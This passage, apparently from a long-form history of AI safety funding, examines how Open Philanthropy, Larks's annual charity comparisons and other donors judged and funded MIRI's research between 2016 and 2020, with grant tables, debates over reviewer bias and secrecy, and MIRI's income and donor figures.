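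Competition makes such a change harder. Christiano expected developers to gain an economic advantage from using powerful systems without restrictions, so a safer but slower kind of AI would lose ground unless nearly everyone agreed to use it. He thought AI researchers would probably not seriously move to another approach without very strong evidence that prosaic alignment was impossible, and that the best way to get this evidence was to try to align prosaic systems and find out why it failed. On this view, even someone who wanted the field to adopt MIRI's kind of AI had a reason to support Christiano's research.

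### Whether idealised results survive approximation

MIRI never expected anyone to run its ideal algorithms, so their value depended on how much of the theory would still hold for the faster algorithms engineers used instead. Filan thought mathematical theories had an advantage here because they can come with margins of error. A computer, for example, keeps working when a few of its transistors fail because its designers allowed for some failures. Shah agreed that good margins would help but doubted that a theory of real reasoners would have any narrow enough to be useful. Existing theories of why deep learning works on new data did not have such narrow margins, except in special cases.

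Demski took a different standard from computer security, where experts want an argument that depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. They do not need an exact model of every attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. A theorem about an ideal agent does not meet this standard until someone shows that the real system resembles the ideal in the relevant ways.

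Kosoy described three ways a theory of ideal agents could help align machine-learning systems. The best would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm, with a proof or very strong evidence that the algorithm meets the definition. Failing that, researchers could prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and then argue, partly from experiments, that a practical one behaves similarly. Similarly, Q-learning has a proof that it eventually finds the best behaviour, while deep Q-learning, which adapts it to neural networks, works in practice without such a proof. The least ambitious option was a theory good enough to model every way a system might fail, along with informal reasons to think a particular algorithm avoids those failures.

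Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about HRAD because they were all directly about the AI system that people would eventually build. He could not see how HRAD contributed to them except by improving people's general understanding of reasoning. Kosoy saw closer links between the plans and her own research. For example, a system that learns what its user values has to translate knowledge from the user's point of view into its own, and she thought a theory of counterfactuals (what would happen if things were different) would be important for this translation.

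## Open Philanthropy's larger grants from 2017 to 2020

Open Philanthropy made three more general-support grants to MIRI between October 2017 and February 2020, totaling $14.1 million. During this period, researchers were arguing over whether a theory of ideal agents, which MIRI was trying to develop, could help with machine learning. Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the first grant and hardly any for the others, and it never said that it had come to find MIRI's research convincing.

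### The sums

| Awarded | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | $1,326,250 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | $3,851,875 |

The grants overlapped, so MIRI received more in some years than these averages suggest. MIRI (2019) put Open Philanthropy's support at $1.4 million for 2018 and about $2.31 million for 2019. The 2018 figure includes $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave for a separate project, which paid programmers and other technical people while they spent three to six months moving into AI safety. The 2019 figure leaves out an increase that came in November, when Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to that year's grant, originally $2,112,500. For 2020 and 2021, MIRI combined the new grant with the second half of the original 2019 one:

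($7.70 million + $1.06 million) ÷ 2 = $4.38 million a year.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year. Its 2017 grant provided $1.25 million a year. Its yearly support exceeded $1.5 million in 2019 and was nearly three times that amount in 2020 and 2021.

The 2017 grant of $1.25 million a year already paid for a larger share of MIRI's work than Open Philanthropy had been willing to fund in 2016. The grant it rejected in 2016 would have covered about 43% of a $3.5 million budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the new grant was half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to spend usefully from 2018 to 2020.

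Open Philanthropy usually tried not to provide more than half of an organisation's funding, because losing a dominant funder could ruin the organisation. The 2017 grant was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. By 2020 Open Philanthropy's share had reached roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget, and it did not explain why it was providing more than half.

### The two reasons for the 2017 grant

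Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than it had expected. Its first reason was an unnamed machine-learning researcher's praise for logical induction. It said it would not normally make a comparable grant to a laboratory because of such praise alone, but in MIRI's case the review added to the arguments from 2016, especially MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, shared values, unusual perspective and long history with the problem. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable.

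The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. The new grant was seven and a half times the 2016 grant in total, and two and a half times as large per year. Because some of that increase had nothing to do with the research, the size of the grant is a poor guide to how far Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI had risen.

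A few months earlier, Daniel Dewey had described himself as ambivalent about using Good Ventures' money to expand MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Dewey was giving his personal view, and Nick Beckstead led the grant investigation. Nate Soares replied to Dewey that staff of the two organisations were still discussing these points, and that he hoped some of the discussion would become public. Open Philanthropy did not mention Dewey's estimate, or how the new review affected it, in its announcement of the grant.

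### How far one review should move a sceptical funder

Open Philanthropy already had nine published reviews of MIRI's papers, most of them unenthusiastic. None of the nine covered logical induction, which MIRI considered its best result, so the new, enthusiastic review was mainly evidence about that result. It would not outweigh the other nine as evidence of the papers' average quality.

Open Philanthropy's claim was not about average quality either, but about a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable. A small chance can grow a great deal and still be small. Suppose Open Philanthropy had thought the chance was 2%, and that such a glowing review was three times as likely if the research really was extremely valuable. The chance would then rise to

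(0.02 × 3) ÷ (0.02 × 3 + 0.98) ≈ 6%.

A funder in this position should still expect the research to disappoint. But if most of the grant's expected value comes from the small chance of a great success, that value has nearly tripled, so the funder can give much more money without contradicting its scepticism.

The strength of the review as evidence depends partly on how many researchers Open Philanthropy had asked. If it had asked 20 outstanding researchers, and each had a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about an unimportant result, there would have been a 64% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy said that it had previously found nobody comparable, but did not say how many people it had asked.

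"Nontrivial" is also too vague to test. Dewey had already given mature HRAD about a 10% chance of being very helpful, which few people would call trivial, and was still ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth. Perhaps the review did less to raise that estimate than to support it with a new kind of evidence, since Dewey had relied heavily on the good judgement of MIRI's staff. The review justified some increase in funding, but without its reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether it justified one this large.

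Dunja, a philosopher of science interested in how funders choose projects, raised this problem in the forum post *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The grant was more than double a typical starting grant from the European Research Council, yet Open Philanthropy had explained it far more briefly than its previous grant of $500,000. When Dunja asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name.

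Dunja wanted a panel of experts to assess the methods as well as the importance of the topic. Dunja also wanted applicants to show their expertise through publications. An open call would then let the funder compare teams. Dunja found no conference papers by MIRI from 2017, but had overlooked the short version of *Logical Induction*, which a refereed conference accepted that year.

The suggestion of a panel is harder to answer. Open Philanthropy had used something like a panel in 2016, and its reasons for not sending logical induction to outside reviewers that year no longer applied in 2017. It could have sent the finished paper to several experts, as it had done with the earlier papers, but it reported only one new review.

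### Wei Dai's comparison with the OpenAI grant

Wei Dai had already questioned the choice of advisors in the discussion of *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. All four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors on the 2016 grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured a machine-learning approach to alignment. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, to which Open Philanthropy had given $30 million in March 2017. Dai could not find any advisors on the OpenAI grant who were similarly likely to be critical, such as HRAD researchers. Dai thought these choices of advisors looked bad for a funder trying to avoid bias and blind spots.

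Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) discloses closer ties than Dai mentioned. Christiano and Amodei lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant was $10 million a year for three years, eight times MIRI's grant that October.

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy then proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy talked to OpenAI's leaders, its own technical advisors, other AI laboratories and organisations focused on safety. It did not describe any reviews of OpenAI's papers like those it had commissioned for MIRI.

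The difference arose because Open Philanthropy's case for the grant depended on the partnership with OpenAI, and reviews of research papers would have shown little about whether a board seat could make OpenAI safer. But the partnership also needed critical examination. A sceptic could have asked how much influence one director would have, or whether the money would help OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner.

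The two decisions also depended on some of the same beliefs. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. The advisors had agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if such AI came that soon through deep learning. A shared error about when advanced AI would arrive, or by what methods, could therefore have led Open Philanthropy to give too little to MIRI and too much to OpenAI, which makes Dai's concern about a common blind spot more serious than a complaint about fairness.

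Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four advisors, replied, speaking for himself, that he was fairly critical of deep learning, the method OpenAI planned to use, but still considered the OpenAI grant a good idea. He could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun with MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning. He agreed that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy and that people were right to demand better, but he was not sure that adding HRAD researchers as advisors was the solution. Open Philanthropy already consulted MIRI's staff regularly, though he did not know whether it had done so about OpenAI.

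Dai replied with the names of eight people who wrote on MIRI's research forum, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy. None had worked for MIRI at the time of the 2016 grant, though three had joined since. They would have had their own bias, because they had chosen to work on MIRI's problems, but including one or two of them would have shown Open Philanthropy which of the advisors' objections a well-informed supporter could answer.

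People interested in machine learning were not always dismissive of MIRI. Christiano was the most optimistic of the four advisors, and the reviewer whose praise led to the larger grant was a machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy gave that praise extra weight because the machine-learning community regarded the reviewer as outstanding, so it was still relying on that community to identify good judges.

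Opinions of the OpenAI grant vary. In a comment on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called it "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had made, judged by the good that would not have happened without it. Dai's complaint was about how Open Philanthropy made the decision, so it stands even if Greenblatt is right.

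### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

In 2019 Open Philanthropy moved the job of recommending the size of MIRI's grants from a single programme officer to a small committee, which also handled several of its other large grantees in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations, but does not name them.

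The members read the organisations' submissions and met to discuss them and how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees and could save some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations to set the grant amounts.

Averaging gives a member with an unusual view more influence than a majority vote would. If four members of a five-person committee want to give $1 million and the fifth wants to give $6 million, a majority vote would produce a grant of $1 million, while averaging would produce one of $2 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement, in keeping with its "hits-based" approach of accepting many failures for a few great successes. The method suited MIRI, which had a few strong admirers among many doubters. But Open Philanthropy did not publish the votes, so outsiders cannot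 tell whether most members favoured a large grant or a few very enthusiastic ones raised the average.

Members were also dividing a budget rather than scoring MIRI's research, so the grant could rise because there was more money to divide, because other grantees needed less, or because MIRI planned to spend more. MIRI's higher planned spending explains most of the increase after 2017. If $4.38 million was 60% of MIRI's yearly budget, the budget was about $7.3 million, nearly three times the $2.5 million that MIRI had estimated in 2017, while Open Philanthropy's share had grown only from half to 60%.

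Open Philanthropy published less explanation for its grants to MIRI as they grew larger. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists what MIRI planned to do with the money: alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Open Philanthropy explained its decision only by saying that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that the committee had set the sum. In 2020 it repeated this explanation almost word for word and left out the list. It later used the same wording for a grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community, so readers can't infer anything particular about MIRI from it.

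If Open Philanthropy still saw the pros and cons the same way, it presumably still doubted the research. It did not say whether any of its technical advisors had changed their minds, whether MIRI's machine-learning agenda had produced anything useful, or what the committee thought of MIRI's work since logical induction.

Open Philanthropy said it had set up the committee because it found grant sizes hard to judge and did not understand each organisation well enough to provide the oversight it wanted. It also believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. The $7.7 million grant, for example, did not mean that Open Philanthropy had recently studied MIRI's mathematics in detail.

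### The reassessment expected in 2018

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was likely to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, around August 2018. It also said that in two to three years it was unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case that the research was valuable. The February 2019 grant fell within that period. None of the pages on the later grants contains or mentions an in-depth reassessment, and the 2019 and 2020 pages refer readers to the earlier explanations.

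Open Philanthropy had called the reassessment likely but had not promised it, and the 2017 grant had already committed it to supporting MIRI for three years. It may also have assessed MIRI privately. But the public never learned whether MIRI had met the conditions for renewal. The first condition was a stronger case for agent foundations that was also easier to evaluate. The favourable review gave that case some support, but the review was anonymous and its reasoning was unpublished, so it was no easier to evaluate. Results from the machine-learning agenda could have met the second condition, but Open Philanthropy said nothing about them.

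Dewey's essay comes closest to a fuller assessment, but it appeared before all three grants and gave one person's opinion. Open Philanthropy made its own last substantial public comment on the research with the 2017 grant, and later awarded MIRI another $10.4 million.

### Ben Delo's share of the 2020 grant

Open Philanthropy at first expected Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, to pay for part of the 2020 grant. Karnofsky (2019) announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo would initially provide about $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to allocate to work meant to improve the long-term future. MIRI reported that $1.46 million of its grant, about 19%, would come from Delo.

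Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership after Delo faced legal charges. Karnofsky later added that it had never received any money from Delo, and that its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had paid for all the grants in question. MIRI's grant stayed the same size.

The change left a discrepancy in the public records. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, which is the full grant minus Delo's intended share. That figure understates Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI by $1.46 million.

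### After 2020

Open Philanthropy's pages on its MIRI grants list no general support after 2020. The committee that would have set the size of another grant closed in February 2022, about when the two-year grant ended.

This does not show that Open Philanthropy had finally decided against agent foundations, because MIRI was no longer looking for much money. MIRI (2024) said it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had smaller plans for alignment research. It had begun to scale back that research in late 2020, less than a year after receiving its largest grant from Open Philanthropy. MIRI came to believe that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It turned to warning policymakers and the public, and did not know how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would pay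 for this work.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million donation in early 2026 from Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's funders. The donation was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI. MIRI credited it to Moskovitz personally and not to Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called. Because MIRI's strategy had changed so much, the donation is not evidence that Moskovitz had come to think more highly of agent foundations.

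## Charity comparisons written for individual donors

Individual donors could not commission reviews of MIRI's research as Open Philanthropy had, so they had to rely on what they could read or ask about. In late 2016 one Effective Altruism Forum reader who was considering giving to MIRI had heard from other researchers that its "grain of truth" paper was impressive. Another reader asked how successful these researchers were and how independent they were of MIRI. They were early in their careers, in areas such as formal logic and game theory, and the would-be donor agreed that their opinion was not strong evidence.

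Open Philanthropy's published review was of limited help to individual donors because it did not compare giving to MIRI with giving to any other charity. In December 2016, Larks, a pseudonymous writer who worked in finance, published the first of a series of annual comparisons, the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader said it dealt with exactly the problem they had been debating. A year later, it was tied for the most upvoted post in the forum's history.

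### The argument over academic recognition

Two exchanges on the forum shortly before Larks's first review show what donors disagreed about. In one, Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI's choice of papers for Open Philanthropy, argued that MIRI had too little to show for its funding. He wanted good papers, esteem from other researchers and contact with industry, both to persuade outsiders that MIRI's insights were real and because he thought these were the most plausible way for the insights to have any effect. He had made a similar complaint four and a half years earlier. His main example was MIRI's decision theory, which he said had "languished in obscurity" after MIRI promoted it widely.

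Lewis also discounted some of the praise for logical induction because he thought Scott Aaronson and Qiaochu Yuan belonged to MIRI's circle. Nate Soares replied that MIRI was on good terms with Aaronson but, as far as he knew, had never worked with him. Yuan had closer ties to MIRI, having been an unpaid intern there in 2013, attended three of its early workshops and sometimes tutored its staff. His enthusiasm is therefore weaker evidence of outside interest than Aaronson's.

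Soares thought it was reasonable for a cautious donor to wait for clearer successes. Whether to give now depended on how much risk a donor would accept and how much they trusted MIRI's mathematical intuitions. He also said that understanding the existing alignment research took the equivalent of several university courses, for which nobody had written a curriculum or textbook. This difficulty may explain why recognition was slow, but it left small donors relying on MIRI's own judgement, which Lewis doubted.

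Academic recognition is also an imperfect test, because it can come late. Soares told Lewis that professional decision theorists had taken a lot of interest in MIRI's approach at a recent conference in Cambridge. About three years later, *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in its field, accepted a paper on MIRI's decision theory. A donor who strictly followed Lewis's rule in 2016 would have missed this, although acceptance does not show that the theory makes AI safer.

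### Cotton-Barratt's case for giving to MIRI

The other exchange followed a post by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), explaining why he was giving to MIRI that year. He expected research based on machine learning to make up a very large share of future safety work, and wanted to counter that a little. He also wanted some people to start early on theories about systems far more powerful than existing ones. He thought this work was harder to do well, but that a lot of later research might depend on it.

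Cotton-Barratt thought Open Philanthropy's comparison of MIRI's output with that of an unsupervised graduate student was unfair. He would have been "ecstatic" if a bright student had worked alone on AI safety for one to three years and produced something like MIRI's results. He believed the reviewers had mainly assessed how impressive the theorems were, whereas he was interested in theory-building, which includes finding useful definitions and asking the right questions.

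One of Open Philanthropy's advisors, who had been a reviewer, answered that they and at least some of the others also cared a lot about theory-building. The advisor quoted outside reviewers who had asked whether MIRI's definitions were the right ones and whether its model of the problem was a good abstraction. These were objections to the theory, regardless of how hard the proofs were. The advisor added that nobody can judge a definition without considering what people can build on it.

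Cotton-Barratt conceded that the reviews had been significantly concerned with theory-building, and said he had first taken these complaints to be about unclear writing. The remaining difference was over how to interpret MIRI's failure to explain why its work was valuable. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that there might not be much to explain. The exchange did not refute his argument for supporting a variety of approaches, but that argument depends on MIRI's approach being reasonably promising, which the reviewers had doubted for reasons he now accepted as relevant.

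Open Philanthropy's staff also made suggestions for individual donors each year. In 2016 Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead included MIRI in a list of ten "reasonably strong options in causes of interest", although both had taken part in the sceptical review of MIRI a few months earlier.

### How Larks compared the charities

Larks wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell did for global health, or what a securities analyst does for investors. GiveWell can estimate the years of life a charity saves, but nobody can measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI, so Larks read a large part of each year's research and judged what each paper contributed. He then weighed each organisation's output against its budget and considered how urgently it needed money.

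To measure urgency, he divided an organisation's cash and pledged funding by its planned spending. At the end of 2019, for example, MIRI had

$9.35 million ÷ $6.8 million a year ≈ 1.4 years

of reserves. He at first thought that one year was plenty. A reader then pointed out that a charity with an annual fundraising drive would be close to bankruptcy once a year, and Larks agreed that 18 months might be more reasonable. In its appeal to donors in 2019, MIRI gave 1.25 to 1.5 years as its own target, so the two were not far apart.

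He gave little credit for publicity or political campaigning, partly because its effects were hard to measure and partly because he thought progress depended on persuading AI researchers. Technical papers were more likely to persuade them, and later researchers could build on that work. A commenter on *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review* also found that technical papers advanced their understanding more often than writing on strategy did, and attributed this to the difficulty of doing useful strategy research.

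Larks also asked whether anyone else would have done the work. This favoured MIRI, because he believed that nobody would pursue agent foundations if MIRI did not. Suppose one project has a 40% chance of being useful but a 75% chance that someone else would do it anyway. Another has only a 10% chance of being useful, but nobody else would attempt it. A donor's money then has the same chance of making a useful difference in each case:

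40% × 25% = 10% × 100% = 10%.

Dewey took the shortage of AI researchers who supported highly reliable agent design as a sign that it was unpromising, while Larks took the shortage of people doing such work as a reason to fund it. Both can be right, since neglect may be evidence that research is less likely to be useful and may also make each person who does it more valuable. But a donor has to consider both, because adding a researcher who is hard to replace does little good if the work has almost no chance of being useful.

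Larks thought Open Philanthropy might have been wrong to ask MIRI for work by newer staff, and compared this to judging a company by its fastest-growing division. He preferred to look at everything an organisation had produced, because good new recruits could hide a decline among the founders and earlier employees.

The reviews covered too many papers for Larks to examine most of them as closely as a specialist would, and he said that he had not generally checked the proofs. He was also not a neutral outsider, since he had interned at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, had friends there and had given it money for years. He disclosed the internship and friendships, and sent drafts to the organisations for comment. He printed his own decisions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could make up their minds first.

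### The reviews of 2016 and 2017

Larks's first review was much more favorable to MIRI than the reviews Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Three of the five papers he chose as the year's most valuable were wholly or partly MIRI's. One was *Logical Induction*. Another, by Andrew Critch, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, which lets two equally powerful programs reach conclusions about each other and cooperate. The third was the "grain of truth" paper, for which MIRI got only partial credit because the lead author worked elsewhere.

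Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers had read none of these three papers, although Soares thought Critch's paper and the "grain of truth" paper more likely to impress academics. Much of the difference between their verdict and Larks's may therefore come from the choice of papers. Larks had little to add on the papers that both he and the reviewers assessed. He did not really follow the mathematics of *Inductive Coherence*, and he spent little time on *Asymptotic Convergence* because logical induction had superseded it. Neither comment conflicts with the reviewers' criticisms.

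Larks compared MIRI mainly with FHI, which had spent about $1.4 million in 2016 to MIRI's $1.75 million. He was more confident that FHI's research would be useful because it dealt with the problem more directly. MIRI's plan might prove unworkable if, for instance, general AI came from simply adding more layers to neural networks. But MIRI's work was harder to replace, and more vital if MIRI was right about the problem. He decided to give to both, with somewhat more to MIRI, and to make a smaller donation to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI).

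He thought MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might be a mistake, since mainstream researchers could do that work and MIRI had less experience with it. Open Philanthropy had expected that it might prefer this agenda to agent foundations. A donor who cared most about whether others could do the work would thus have wanted MIRI to pursue a different agenda from a donor who cared most about contact with current AI.

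In 2017 Larks found nothing from MIRI to match *Logical Induction*. Three of the six papers he discussed seemed mainly to explain earlier work more clearly. MIRI told him that some of its main achievements that year were posts on its research forum, including a solution to a problem about how agents in a game can model one another stably. Larks found the posts interesting but did not give MIRI credit for them yet. He wanted finished papers, because outsiders could hardly evaluate anything else. He acknowledged that counting the posts would make MIRI look much more productive, perhaps even more productive than in 2016.

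Another paper by Critch shows the limits of his technical judgement. In it, two people with different beliefs jointly commission an AI system. If each judges the deal by their own present beliefs, the best agreement has the system give increasing weight to whoever predicts the world better. Larks thought this showed that one of the assumptions was wrong, because someone with mistaken beliefs would surely want the system to use its better knowledge to help them, not start ignoring them.

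A researcher whose work was in the review replied that the deal is a kind of bet. Suppose Alice is sure that the Alpha Centauri system has more than ten planets, and Bob is sure that it has fewer. A system that will serve Alice if she is right and Bob if he is right looks excellent to both. Specialists could correct Larks in the comments, but donors who read only the review would have missed the correction.

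He still made significant donations to MIRI and GCRI in 2017, and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, the forecasting project. He called MIRI's work a long-shot bet on its particular view of how AI would develop, but "basically irreplaceable". He also had fewer alternatives that year, because FHI, otherwise a strong candidate, had asked him to leave it out, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, was not looking for money.

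### MIRI stops publishing most of its results

In November 2018 MIRI announced that from then on it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Larks had known for about a year that MIRI planned some secret research, but had understood that it would mostly add to the existing programmes. The table shows what he discussed under MIRI's name each year, beside the spending he compared it with.

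| Year | MIRI's spending | Public work Larks discussed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.75 million | Eight papers, including *Logical Induction* |
| 2017 | $1.9 million | Six papers, a book and several essays and forum posts |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | Four blog posts or series |
| 2019 | $6 million | Two papers |
| 2020 | $7.5 million | Three forum posts or series |

MIRI's spending more than quadrupled in four years while its public output shrank. Its cost-effectiveness therefore had to fall by Larks's method, even if the unpublished research was excellent.

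Larks took the case for secrecy seriously. Some safety research might help people build dangerous AI, and researchers who had to publish everything might avoid such work. Donors who refused to fund secret research would be rewarding people for revealing things they should keep secret. Larks also doubted that anyone else was clearly better suited to such work.

Larks argued that donors who paid for research they could not see were easy to deceive. MIRI might be silent because it had made important discoveries, or because it had "failed to produce anything publishable". Its researchers might also enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or be doing something wrong. Larks did not accuse them of any of this, but he thought an outsider would see much the same thing in every case. He added that hiding the best work could make the whole field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

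Larks considered several ways donors could deal with MIRI's secrecy. They could rely on the researchers' character, but he did not think the morals of staff at MIRI, or at many other organisations, were impeccable and well understood enough for that. Employees might expose wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas. His most practical suggestion was for a few major donors to read the secret research and tell smaller donors whether it was worth supporting. He wrote that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not told him. Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate, but it did not say in its announcements of the 2019 and 2020 grants whether it had read any unpublished work.

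Larks said that MIRI had been very generous with its time in helping him understand its work, but this was no substitute for results he could read. He wrote that he could not "in good faith" donate to MIRI that year, though he had donated for many years because of its groundbreaking work. He also cited its large budget and reserves as reasons not to donate. He gave instead to CHAI, whose work had impressed him, and again to GCRI.

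Larks based his decision on the evidence available to him and had not concluded that MIRI's research had become worse. His standard was in one respect stricter than an expert reviewer's. A reviewer can check the proof in a confidential paper, as Dewey and Paul Christiano had been able to look at logical induction before its release. Larks needed work that his readers could examine too, because he wrote his reviews to help them judge for themselves.

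### Leaving the choice to a fund

Donors who could not judge MIRI themselves could give to a fund and let its managers choose. The main such fund was the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism set up in 2017. Beckstead managed it at first, and Larks saw little use in this arrangement because Beckstead already helped distribute Open Philanthropy's much larger budget. By the end of 2017, the fund had made one fairly small grant related to AI safety and still held 96% of its money.

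After criticism on the forum, the Centre brought in new managers. Larks thought much better of the fund in 2019. It supported many small projects that individual donors would never have found, and one manager, Oliver Habryka, published long explanations of the grants. But more than a quarter of the money still went to major organisations. Larks thought many donors could evaluate those organisations themselves and gave to the fund to reach smaller projects.

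This objection is strongest for organisations that publish their research. For an organisation like MIRI, a fund manager with good contacts might know things that readers couldn't learn from its papers. But Larks was wary of relying on contacts. He thought many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area looked for clever people who seemed to understand the problem, and so gave too much to skilled talkers and to their own friends.

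He preferred a model in which new organisations get their money from people who know them well. As they mature and build a record that strangers can check, they can turn to a larger group of less expert donors, as a start-up does when it goes public. MIRI was one of the oldest organisations in the field and had one of the largest budgets, but it had moved the other way, and strangers could check less of its recent work than in 2016.

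### Judging MIRI from what remained public

Larks's opinion of the secrecy had changed little by the end of 2019. He called one of MIRI's two papers that year excellent. The paper, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some from FHI and OpenAI, dealt with the danger that training might produce a system that pursues its own goal. Larks also valued the workshops MIRI helped run for computer scientists, which had led to several hires in the field.

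Two academic philosophers had also criticised MIRI's decision theory that year. Larks thought their objections to the theory itself were mistaken, which he counted in MIRI's favour. But the philosophers persuaded him that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were criticising, and he suspected that secrecy had worsened their isolation from academia. MIRI responded by pointing to the paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted. This was a fair reply to the charge of isolation, but the paper was already public in 2017 and contained nothing about the newer, secret research.

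The most direct public evidence about that research was MIRI's own report that progress in 2019 had been slower than it expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought differences in how organisations rated themselves mostly reflected their optimism or salesmanship rather than their results. That is a good reason not to rank charities by their own reports, but a weaker reason to ignore an admission that could cost an organisation donations.

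In 2020 Larks again found MIRI very difficult to evaluate. Just after he published that year's review, MIRI announced that the main line of research it had pursued since 2017 was not making enough progress and that it would change direction. Larks added the news to his review but had no time to work out what it meant.

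## MIRI's income and donors, 2015–2019

Larks stopped donating because he could no longer see most of MIRI's research, but there is little sign that published assessments had much effect on donations overall, apart from Open Philanthropy's own grants. MIRI's income rose from about $1.7 million in 2015 to $5.9 million in 2017, then fell to $4.8 million in 2019. Cryptocurrency, matching campaigns and a few institutions account for most of these changes, although by 2019 several donors had told MIRI that its secrecy was a problem for them.

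### Yearly finances

Most US charities file a yearly tax return called Form 990, and the news organisation ProPublica publishes the figures. The table combines the returns in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* with what MIRI reported receiving from Open Philanthropy each year.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end | Received from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
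| 2015 | $1.66 million | $1.65 million | $2.26 million | None |
| 2016 | $2.36 million | $1.76 million | $3.10 million | $0.50 million |
| 2017 | $5.94 million | $2.12 million | $7.65 million | $1.25 million |
| 2018 | $5.71 million | $3.66 million | $8.91 million | $1.40 million |
| 2019 | $4.76 million | $6.05 million | $8.62 million | About $2.31 million |

MIRI took in about $7,000 more than it spent in 2015. Open Philanthropy reported income of $1.6 million against expenses of $1.65 million, but that income figure is roughly what donors gave, before investment income and other receipts.

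Net assets, what an organisation owns minus what it owes, are only a rough guide to reserves because some assets are hard to spend. For example, MIRI's audited accounts treat the cost of renovating its office as an asset that loses value over time. Open Philanthropy estimated that MIRI had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve during the 2016 investigation, which is between MIRI's net assets at the start and end of that year.

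Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million in October 2017, but MIRI's own total for the year, $5,849,500, includes only the first $1.25 million, so the jump in 2017 did not come from counting several years of the grant at once. The contributions on MIRI's tax return for that year are within about $3,000 of its own total. The gap is larger for 2018, when MIRI counted just over $5.1 million in contributions and the return shows $5.5 million. MIRI warned of small differences in how it tracked donations, but did not explain one of this size.

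### Who gave the money

In 2015 MIRI relied mainly on individual donors. Its revenue that year consisted of $960,000 from two fundraisers, $467,000 in other gifts and $167,000 in grants (MIRI 2016). The investor Peter Thiel stopped giving that year, but total contributions grew by 28%, partly because an anonymous new donor gave $219,000. The largest individual gift that MIRI listed for 2016 was $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist and co-founder of Recursion Pharmaceuticals who later joined MIRI's board.

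MIRI had 491 donors in 2015, 571 in 2016, 745 in 2017 and 637 in 2018. A much smaller group provided most of the money. In the December 2017 fundraiser, 42 people gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each, totaling $631,595, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). Another 75 gave between $500 and $5,000, totaling $113,556.

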